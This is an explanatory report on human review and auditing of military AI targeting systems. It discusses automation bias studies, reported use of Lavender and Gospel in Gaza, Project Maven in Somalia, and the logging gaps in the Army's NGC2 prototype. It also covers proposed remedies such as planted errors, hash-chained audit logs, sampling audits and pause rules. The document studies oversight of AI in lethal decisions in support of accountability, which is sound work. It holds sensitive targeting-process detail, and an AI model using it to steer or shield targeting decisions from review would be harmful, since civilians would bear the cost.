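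The title of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the study's evidence. The researchers compared two groups that differ in many ways, and trained neither. Once the analysis controlled for who was a cadet, participants' knowledge of AI had no measurable effect on errors. The Army's selection of cadets, their general military training or their effort on the test could explain the result just as well as lessons on AI could. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

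There are other reasons not to apply the 8.3 percent to a targeting cell. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots came into wide use in between. The survey took about 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. Nobody was tired or had a superior asking for more targets. The test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

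### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of two targeting systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 shows how pressure can weaken human review. Gospel suggests buildings and other physical sites as possible targets, while Lavender suggests people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 article that made the second system known, reports that the system rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct for about 90 percent of them. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers act on its output without examining the intelligence behind it.

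The figure of 20 seconds per review comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. and who handled dozens of names a day. B. used the time to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not expose a civilian man marked by mistake, and B. said most mistakes involved a Hamas member who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The true number may have been higher, because B. said officers lowered the score required for a strike on days when they ran short of targets, and an error rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence of the rate at a lower one.

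The Israeli military (IDF) denies this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies operatives or predicts whether a person is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In a longer statement (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF added that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target and that neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing one.

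*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that the military's statements and the accounts of Abraham's sources can both be largely true, because the statements set out rules and the sources describe what officers did. It also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to assess them. A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that readers should treat unnamed sources with great caution.

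Later reporting casts doubt on 20 seconds as a typical review time, but it supports the more serious claim in Abraham's account that some targets received no meaningful check. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished, and found that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". But two of the Post's sources said that the army had cut the number of human-source confirmations needed for a Lavender prediction from two to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

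If B.'s account is accurate, automation bias explains only part of what happened, because the army had told officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Kahn and colleagues distinguish a policy like this from an individual's bias and attribute it to senior commanders. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would have achieved little while their superiors were shouting, in B.'s words, "Bring us more targets". According to the Post, reports to commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so commanders could not adjust their trust accordingly. Labelling each finding with its origin would have been a simple improvement.

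B. also argued that the machine deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well make people worse judges. But to know whether Lavender was better, the army would have had to give people and the system the same cases and compare their errors, and no such comparison is public.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

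The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airfield. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the captain relied on what others called out. The investigators concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

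The crew therefore misread correct data rather than considering a machine's advice and refusing it. An instruction to trust the system more would have helped only if it had made someone read the altitude again. Two readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. An officer checking a name on Lavender's list, by contrast, needed evidence from elsewhere, because a second look at the same screen would have been useless. Telling reviewers how much to trust machines does not tell them which of these checks to make.

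### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the launcher example, the analyst would first look at the image without the yellow box and write "long vehicle, possibly a crane, 60 percent sure". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). When about 200 people chose healthier ingredients for meals in an experiment, these methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective methods least, so officers may look for ways around them.

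Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the advice can still be misled by it. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and civilian participants still changed to the wrong answer in 18 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. Recording a first judgment also takes time that a unit with a thousand recommendations a day may not have. A commander could require it for targets near civilians and for a random sample of the rest, which would also help analysts keep their manual skills.

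Another remedy is to plant errors among the real recommendations. Reviewers of a good system rarely see a mistake, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Participants missed 7 percent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. To counter this problem, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that they were fake. If an analyst reviews 100 recommendations per shift and one is wrong, adding five planted errors would raise the share of wrong ones from 1 percent to almost 6.

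Planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a ten-year-old label on a building that has since become a clinic. If they are easy to recognise, analysts will learn to spot only the planted errors. The unit should also plant some recommendations that look odd but are right, because otherwise analysts can score well by rejecting anything unusual. Someone could act on a fake target, so the software must make it impossible to send a planted recommendation to a weapon, and a named person outside the review team should keep a list of the planted recommendations. Units that cannot guarantee this should plant errors only in exercises.

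Rotating reviewers helps with fatigue. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. This supports short turns at the screen, but a new reviewer needs time to learn what the last one knew about an area. Changing reviewers between shifts seems less disruptive than changing them in the middle of a difficult case.

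Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as the people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation did not report. Two people looking at the same screen may each rely on the other. A second reviewer is more useful when working separately, without knowing the first one's answer.

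In the same experiment, one of the better tests of training, teaching participants about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that experiencing failures works better than being warned about them. They let some of their 24 participants encounter wrong advice while learning to run a simulated process plant, and these participants later checked the system's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Kahn and colleagues cite a newer review that similarly concludes that designs work best when they make users verify advice independently. Training on the Minab case should therefore have analysts search old records for buildings that have changed use, because a lecture about the strike would not break their habit of relying on alerts.

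Feedback on outcomes is necessary, but it can push reviewers from accepting advice by habit to rejecting it by habit. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Feedback should therefore show the reviewer's own record beside the system's on the same cases. The same researchers later found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output slightly. Analysts may therefore be more willing to use a tool that lets them correct "launcher" to "heavy vehicle" than one that offers only "accept" and "reject".

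Armed forces also have trouble getting the feedback. A unit may learn what it hit, but it seldom learns what a rejected target was, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects sound advice may never find out. To catch these errors, someone has to check a sample of rejections against later imagery or other reports.

None of these experiments took place in a working targeting cell, so the size of the effects there is unknown. Recording first judgments and practising on real failures have the strongest evidence, and a unit can try both without new technology. Neither will help much if commanders reward only the number of approvals.

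### Why a 98 percent approval rate proves nothing

Suppose that three units each review 1,000 recommendations and approve 980 of them.

| Unit | Wrong recommendations received | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

Three units can all report an approval rate of 98 percent even though their reviewers differ widely in how well they judge advice. Unit A's reviewers make no mistakes. Unit B's reject only good advice and would do no worse by approving everything. Unit C has a poorer system, and its reviewers reject 2 percent of the right recommendations and 2 percent of the wrong ones, as they would if they chose at random.

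A unit needs two other rates: the share of wrong recommendations its reviewers reject and the share of right ones they reject. Reviewers in Unit A reject all of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. Those in Unit B reject none of the wrong ones and about 2 percent of the right ones, and those in Unit C reject 2 percent of each.

Planted errors give an estimate of the first rate if there are enough of them. If reviewers catch eight out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 49 and 94 percent. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to 67 to 89 percent. A small cell may need several weeks to plant that many errors, and should report the range along with the score.

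The unit can look for errors that nobody planted by having other analysts recheck a random sample of approvals and rejections with fresh evidence, without telling them what the first reviewer decided. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no error, the error rate among all approvals is probably below 1 percent. A unit that approves 980 recommendations a day could still be approving nine wrong ones daily.

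Comparing reviewers' first judgments with their final decisions helps show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an analyst initially disagreed with the system on 60 recommendations, and rechecking shows that the system was right on 40 and the analyst on 20. If the analyst switched to the system's answer in 34 of the 40 cases (85 percent) and 15 of the 20 (75 percent), the analyst was deferring almost regardless of who was right. An analyst who switched in 34 of the 40 but only four of the 20 would be using the advice well. One who hardly ever switched, even when the system was right, would show signs of algorithm aversion. This calculation should exclude cases in which the analyst and the system agreed from the start, because they would inflate the result, as they did in the West Point figures.

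Commanders should not respond to a high approval rate by setting a rejection quota. Unit A's reviewers had already found every error, so a 5 percent quota would force them to reject 30 sound recommendations.

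## Recording advice and decisions, and auditing the record

To recheck a decision, an auditor needs to know what the system proposed and what the reviewer did about it. US Central Command has been unable to establish even whether software was involved in one of its strikes. On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said that month that computer vision from Project Maven had helped find the targets. The strike in question hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

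Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes a Central Command spokesperson saying both that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" and that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Software may have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death, since he was a bystander and the car may have been the right target. Later reviews are unlikely to settle the matter, because the hundreds of military civilian harm assessments that Airwars has read do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

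### What an audit log has to contain

An audit log is a protected record of the system's inputs, its recommendation, what the human saw and what the human decided. It is complete enough when someone who was not involved can reconstruct the decision without interviewing anyone. The table shows what a log could look like for the suspected launcher in the walled yard if a hurried reviewer had approved the strike.

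| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and provenance | Drone image from 09:12; site record last confirmed 14 months ago | Whether the evidence was out of date |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, showing labels that score above 0.80 | Whether the current version would make the same mistake |
| Output | "Launcher" 0.94, "crane lorry" 0.04 | Whether the error came from the system or the reviewer |
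| Screen | Saved copy of the display, with the score but not the age of the record | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
| Times | Opened 09:20, source image never opened, decided 09:22 | Whether the reviewer checked anything |
| Decision and reasons | Approved by the duty targeting officer: "known launcher site" | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Warnings overridden | "Site record over 12 months old", dismissed 09:21, no reason given | Whether anyone had notice of the risk |
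| Outcome | Struck 10:15; visit by engineers six days later found a crane lorry | Whether the decision was right |

The software should save the display as the officer saw it, because an auditor who opens the same file a month later, with a different clearance, may see a different screen. If the advice comes from a language model, the software should also save the officer's exact question and the full answer, since the model may answer differently the next time. A window may stay open for nine minutes while the reviewer is away from the desk, so a record of which sources the reviewer opened is better evidence of review than the time the window was open.

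The log should also include rejected recommendations and a sample of the objects that scored too low to appear on the screen. Without that sample, auditors can study the system's false alarms but not the launchers it missed.

Spending 30 seconds logging each of 1,000 recommendations a day would take reviewers more than eight hours in total, so the software should fill in everything except their reasons. If the only option on the menu for reasons were "concur", reviewers could complete the form, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. Naming the one piece of evidence that mattered most would take reviewers a few seconds longer and give the auditor something to check.

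Even a label on AI-generated intelligence would have helped in al-Rawi's case. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If such a label had followed each product into the strike file in 2024, Central Command could have looked up whether the file included AI-generated intelligence.

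### How chained hashes reveal changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it after a strike goes wrong. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, which serves as the text's fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one comma in the text gives an entirely different result. In a chained log, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

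hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the latest entry, hₙ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end.

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its fingerprint is the last two digits of the entry plus three times the previous fingerprint. Starting from zero, the entries 40, 25 and 63 give the fingerprints 40, 45 and 98. If somebody later changes the second entry to 26, the fingerprints become 40, 46 and 01, and the last one no longer matches the 98 that an auditor wrote down. A forger could defeat this version by also changing the third entry to 60, which brings the last fingerprint back to 98. Cryptographers design functions such as SHA-256 to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

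A unit could use the method as follows.

1. The software gives each entry a serial number and a time, then calculates its fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.
2. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to an office outside the unit, such as an inspector general's. The fingerprint is only 64 characters long and does not reveal the entries.
3. Auditors later recalculate all the fingerprints, starting with the first entry, and compare the results with the copies in the outside office.
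4. If the 14:00 copy matches and the 15:00 copy does not, someone has changed, added or removed an entry from that hour.

Without outside copies of the fingerprints, anyone who controls the log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving no visible fault in the chain. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who described chained time stamps in 1991, founded a company that solved this problem by printing a fingerprint each week in the classified advertisements of The New York Times, so anyone forging an old entry would also have had to replace the printed copies.

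Chaining does not show whether an entry was true when it was written. If an officer types "image checked" without looking at the image, the chain preserves the false entry. A decision that two officers reach over the phone never enters the chain. Someone can also delete the newest entries before the next hourly copy goes out. Chaining can detect a changed entry but cannot restore the original text, so the unit needs a backup elsewhere. Auditors can find some missing entries by comparing the log with other records. If a unit has released 212 weapons and logged 205 approvals, it must explain the seven releases without a logged approval.

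### The NGC2 prototype

In 2025, the US Army discovered that a new command network kept no record of its users' actions. The network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data and applications. That July, the Army gave the defence company Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot see what users are doing".

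Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters article on the memo, that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that no log tracked what they did. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access. The first press report on the memo, Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

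Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Garciga told Reuters in October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

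None of those who replied disputed that the log was missing on September 5. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, came closest to explaining why. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes him as saying of Anduril's software, Lattice, that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". He said these features had not been part of the initial prototype. If logging was one of them, Anduril could have provided it from the start. A unit should therefore make a practice decision before it first uses a system, and have an outsider try to reconstruct that decision from the log.

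Army under secretary Mike Obadal objected to the memo itself. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business", he said, and he said officials should raise such concerns in conversation. A conversation may well get a fault repaired sooner, but it leaves no record. Officials who raise a concern in person should also write it down, so that an auditor can later establish when the Army learned of the fault and who decided to carry on.

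By 2026 the Army was monitoring the software much more closely. In a July exercise in the Mojave Desert, NGC2 ran more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams scan the applications continuously, and that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected one behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an August report by Congress's auditors, says an Army evaluation from early 2026 left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. It also gives a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. In September the III Armored Corps began to receive the network and computing layers, without the data and applications (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded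 nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

The Army has said more in public about scanning applications than about recording what officers do with the applications' advice. The two tasks need different logs. A security log might show that an officer opened the targeting application at 09:20 and closed it at 09:31, but not which recommendation the officer approved or whether the officer had seen a warning.

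Making software easier to use can also make its log less accurate. An early version of the tablet software required soldiers to keep typing long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers redesign it so that soldiers log in once. The change was sensible, but if a second soldier then picks up the tablet, the log may attribute that soldier's decisions to the first. An amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1* (2026) would authorise a pilot programme on technology for proving which human authorised a "consequential" action. A fingerprint sensor for each approval might be enough at a headquarters, but it would not help a soldier wearing gloves.

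### Who audits, and what counts as an error

Auditors should come from outside both the unit and the company that supplied the software, because both would look bad if the audit found many errors. They also need security clearance and enough experience of targeting to recognise a weak argument for a strike, and few people meet all these requirements. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) would be an obvious place to find them, because it assesses new weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, with projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying equipment.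 According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Congress's auditors found that the remaining staff had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they did not know well.

The auditors start with a list of every recommendation from the period, including those that reviewers rejected or let expire. A random number generator then picks the cases to audit. It should run only after the log for the period has closed, so that the unit can't find out which files will be audited and tidy them up in advance. Two auditors separately judge each recommendation without seeing the reviewer's decision, and a third settles disagreements. The auditors then open the rest of the file and assess how the reviewer handled the recommendation.

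Auditors should agree on what counts as an error before they open any files. A label is wrong if it was false at the time, so a launcher that drove away an hour later doesn't count against the system. A reviewer who approved a correct label without opening a source made a procedural error. Staff can also follow procedure and still cause a bad outcome. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the staff had followed standard procedures. Auditors who checked only procedure would record that strike as correct. If they recorded the outcome separately, someone would have to ask whether the procedures were good enough.

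Some cases will remain unresolved because nobody learned what was in the vehicle. If the auditors draw 300 cases, find 30 errors and cannot resolve another 60, the error rate in the sample is between 10 and 30 percent. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give 12.5 percent, which is right only if they have the same error rate as the resolved ones. The rates may differ, since a unit is less likely to get good evidence about a remote village than about an airfield.

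### What a random sample can show

In a simpler example, the auditors resolve all 300 cases and find 30 errors. Their best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, but another random sample from the same log would probably contain a few more or fewer errors. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence range extends about two standard errors in each direction. Wilson's formula, which is slightly more accurate, gives 7 to 14 percent. If the next audit finds 24 errors in 300 cases, the commander should not yet announce an improvement, because a difference that small could easily be chance.

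If the auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, they would draw 300 correct cases only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That result might be good enough for a tool that schedules fuel deliveries, but it is much less reassuring if the errors are strikes on schools.

Auditors need far larger samples to find rare errors. If an error occurs once in 1,000 recommendations, the probability of seeing at least one in n random cases is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 300 cases, that is 26 percent. To reach 95 percent, the auditors need about 3,000 cases. At half an hour per case, one person would need 1,500 hours, or almost 190 eight-hour days, and might find only one example of the error.

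A targeted sample finds rare, serious errors faster by concentrating on the cases where they are most likely. In an invented example, a unit logs 30,000 recommendations in a month, and 30 of them are mistakes that could kill many civilians. Most of the 30 involve old records of buildings near homes or schools.

| Group from which auditors draw 300 cases | Recommendations | Grave errors | Chance of finding at least one |
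|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 30,000 | 30 | 26% |
| Buildings near homes or schools, with records over a year old | 2,000 | 24 | 98% |

The result from the targeted sample applies only to the group of 2,000 cases it came from. If the auditors find four grave errors in the 300 cases they sampled, or 1.3 percent, they can estimate that the group contains about 27. Applying that rate to the whole log would give 400, which is far too many.

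Auditors can also select cases in which someone overrode a warning, decided within seconds, or approved a target that a colleague had rejected. But a targeted sample requires somebody to think of the danger first. An auditor who examines only old records of buildings will miss a new software fault that mislabels fishing boats. Most units should therefore draw both kinds of sample every month and report the results separately.

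### Maven in Somalia

Researchers outside the military cannot sample its logs, so they have to infer what they can from public records of strikes. The group Airwars tried this for Somalia in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, an analysis dated November 18, 2026, which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The journalist Katrina Manson writes in a new book on Project Maven that its image models reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it.

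Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives these Airwars figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in the average to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes did so before Maven and a little over 30 afterwards, so the rise could be due to chance.

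Other changes could explain both increases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made wider use of contractors. The designation came nine months before Maven, so it was in force for part of the earlier period and all of the later one. Comparing only the months between March and December 2017 with the following year would better separate Maven's effect from the designation's, though it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

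The software may have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and the number of strikes rose. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. It is unclear whether accuracy was this low in Somalia, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

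The Intercept's analysis supports its subtitle's claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. It does not show that Maven increased harm, though the headline may suggest this, and the article calls establishing the role of AI "nigh impossible". Palantir answered that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply contains no figures. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute with one field in its records showing whether Maven assisted each strike. Analysts could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months, under the same rules.

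### Judging a strike by the sensors that chose it

Even a complete log will mislead auditors if it records the outcome wrongly. The easiest way to record the outcome is to look at drone video from after the strike, which often comes from the same sensor that was used to suggest the target. The video can show that the missile hit a truck but usually not who the men inside were, and an analyst who took them for fighters before the strike will probably do so again. If 20 out of 100 strikes killed civilians who were mistaken for fighters, and the video exposes only two of those mistakes, the unit will report an error rate of 2 percent instead of 20.

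In Somalia, for example, US Africa Command repeatedly claimed that its airstrikes had killed no civilians. The Nation reports that Amnesty International researchers then interviewed survivors and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes. They studied only one region, Lower Shabelle, so their result does not give a rate for the whole country. Witnesses can also be wrong or under pressure from an armed group, and a family may not know or admit that a relative was a fighter. But errors in testimony have different causes than errors in drone data, so it is valuable when the two sources agree.

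Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. In a test of object detection, this would count as a success for Maven because there was a vehicle on the road. An auditor would need to know who was inside to judge whether attacking it was right.

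The outcome field should therefore name its source, and auditors should count an outcome as confirmed only if some of the evidence is independent of the original recommendation. They could use hospital records, interviews, a site visit or images from another sensor. They should also expect results to arrive late. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike. If the audit log closes a case after 30 days, auditors cannot add a correction like this to the record.

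### Reporting incidents and near misses

Audits happen at intervals, but an incident report can warn other units the same day. The most useful reports describe near misses, such as when the system labels a crane lorry as a launcher and a reviewer catches the mistake in time. Staff have less to hide because nobody was hurt, and other units may soon encounter the same fault. The report should include the case's serial number in the log so that others can examine the evidence instead of relying on one officer's summary.

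Public incident databases are a poor substitute for records of advice and decisions because they usually depend on press stories. The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to a reported "AI-enabled target recognition error". Nobody has established that such an error occurred. If researchers later count the entry as a recognition failure, they may recommend better image models when the actual problem was an old database.

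American aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers and removed their names before sharing the lessons. NASA does not license or punish pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. A military scheme could also send reports to a body that does not discipline people and waive penalties for prompt reports, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate violations. Reporting would still be harder than in aviation, because a pilot usually knows when two aircraft came too close, while a targeting officer may never learn that a label was wrong.

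### Secrecy, suppliers and liability

Armed forces have good reasons to keep audit logs secret. A log reveals which sensors watched a place and what made the system suspicious, and an enemy who learned that a tool fails under overcast skies would wait for clouds. Secrecy also protects a command from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two motives explains a refusal to release a log. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. It had published casualty estimates before, so the claim that any such figure would help the enemy is hard to accept.

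Auditors with security clearances who answer to someone outside the command could read everything and publish only totals, such as how many cases they sampled, how many were wrong and how many they could not resolve. Congress can also compel disclosure, and the Pentagon made its admission about Yemen in a report that Congress requires. Freedom of information law is a weaker tool because it exempts properly classified material, but it makes the Army treat some AI output as official records. The Army's chief information officer issued guidance on this in September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*).

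If the log exists only in a supplier's own format, auditors depend on that supplier to read it, and if the supplier deletes old versions of a model, nobody can rerun a disputed case. The contract should give the government a readable copy of the log and access to every model version it has used. With more than 60 suppliers in NGC2, each recommendation also needs one serial number that stays with it across applications. Anduril leads the work on the platform's common data layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). If the log sits in that layer, companies whose software gives the advice will also maintain the evidence about it, so the Army should keep the outside copies of the fingerprints itself.

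Fear of liability can make people write less. An officer who expects a prosecutor to read the log may enter "reviewed all available sources" every time, and a company's lawyers may prefer that engineers not describe a fault in an email. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This encourages a company to report the faults it knows about but discourages it from looking for others. It is uncertain how courts would apply the test to software that changes every week, because such software may never have had precise specifications.

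A good log protects careful people. An officer who opened the sources, recorded a doubt and was overruled can prove it. Without a log, investigators have only the memories of people who may be blaming one another.

### Pausing a system after grave harm

An audit every few months is too slow after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes that Congress require three responses to credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would suspend the system for comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the government would publicly explain what part the system played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, where engineers stop releasing new features once a service exceeds its agreed number of failures. The International Committee of the Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending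 military AI systems when there are doubts about their reliability or lawfulness. The House defence bill, which would extend Pentagon policy to decision-support systems, contains no automatic pause.

The strongest practical objection concerns the words "comparable missions". Hudson notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If they all count as comparable, a single strike on a school would halt most of the air campaign, and a government at war is unlikely to accept that rule. An enemy could also invent atrocities to trigger it. If the staff kept choosing targets by hand during the pause, they might make more mistakes than they did with the software.

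A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. After the Minab strike, on which the Pentagon has still published no findings, commanders could have paused attacks on buildings whose records were out of date and continued to strike launchers that a sensor had detected that morning. The pause would have applied to the targets rather than the software, so nobody could have avoided it by switching to paper. To guard against invented reports, the rule could require evidence that the enemy does not control, such as commercial satellite images, and require an official outside the command to decide within 24 hours.

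Auditors would then use the pause to draw a targeted sample. One disaster shows almost nothing about how often such errors occur, but auditors can use it to choose which records to check. If they examined 300 other buildings with similarly old records and found that five had become schools or clinics, the command would know that Minab was not an isolated mistake and could remove those five from the target list that day.

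## Recognising that a network, its data or a model has degraded

An audit may uncover bad records weeks after they have misled someone, but an officer on shift needs to notice within minutes when the information on the screen becomes unreliable. A degraded command network still works in part but is slow, cut off at times, incomplete, out of date or corrupted. Military writers also use the phrase "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited" communications, which appears in Royal Australian Air Force teaching material on AI. A decision-support system can get worse even when the network is fine, if someone changes or withdraws the model.

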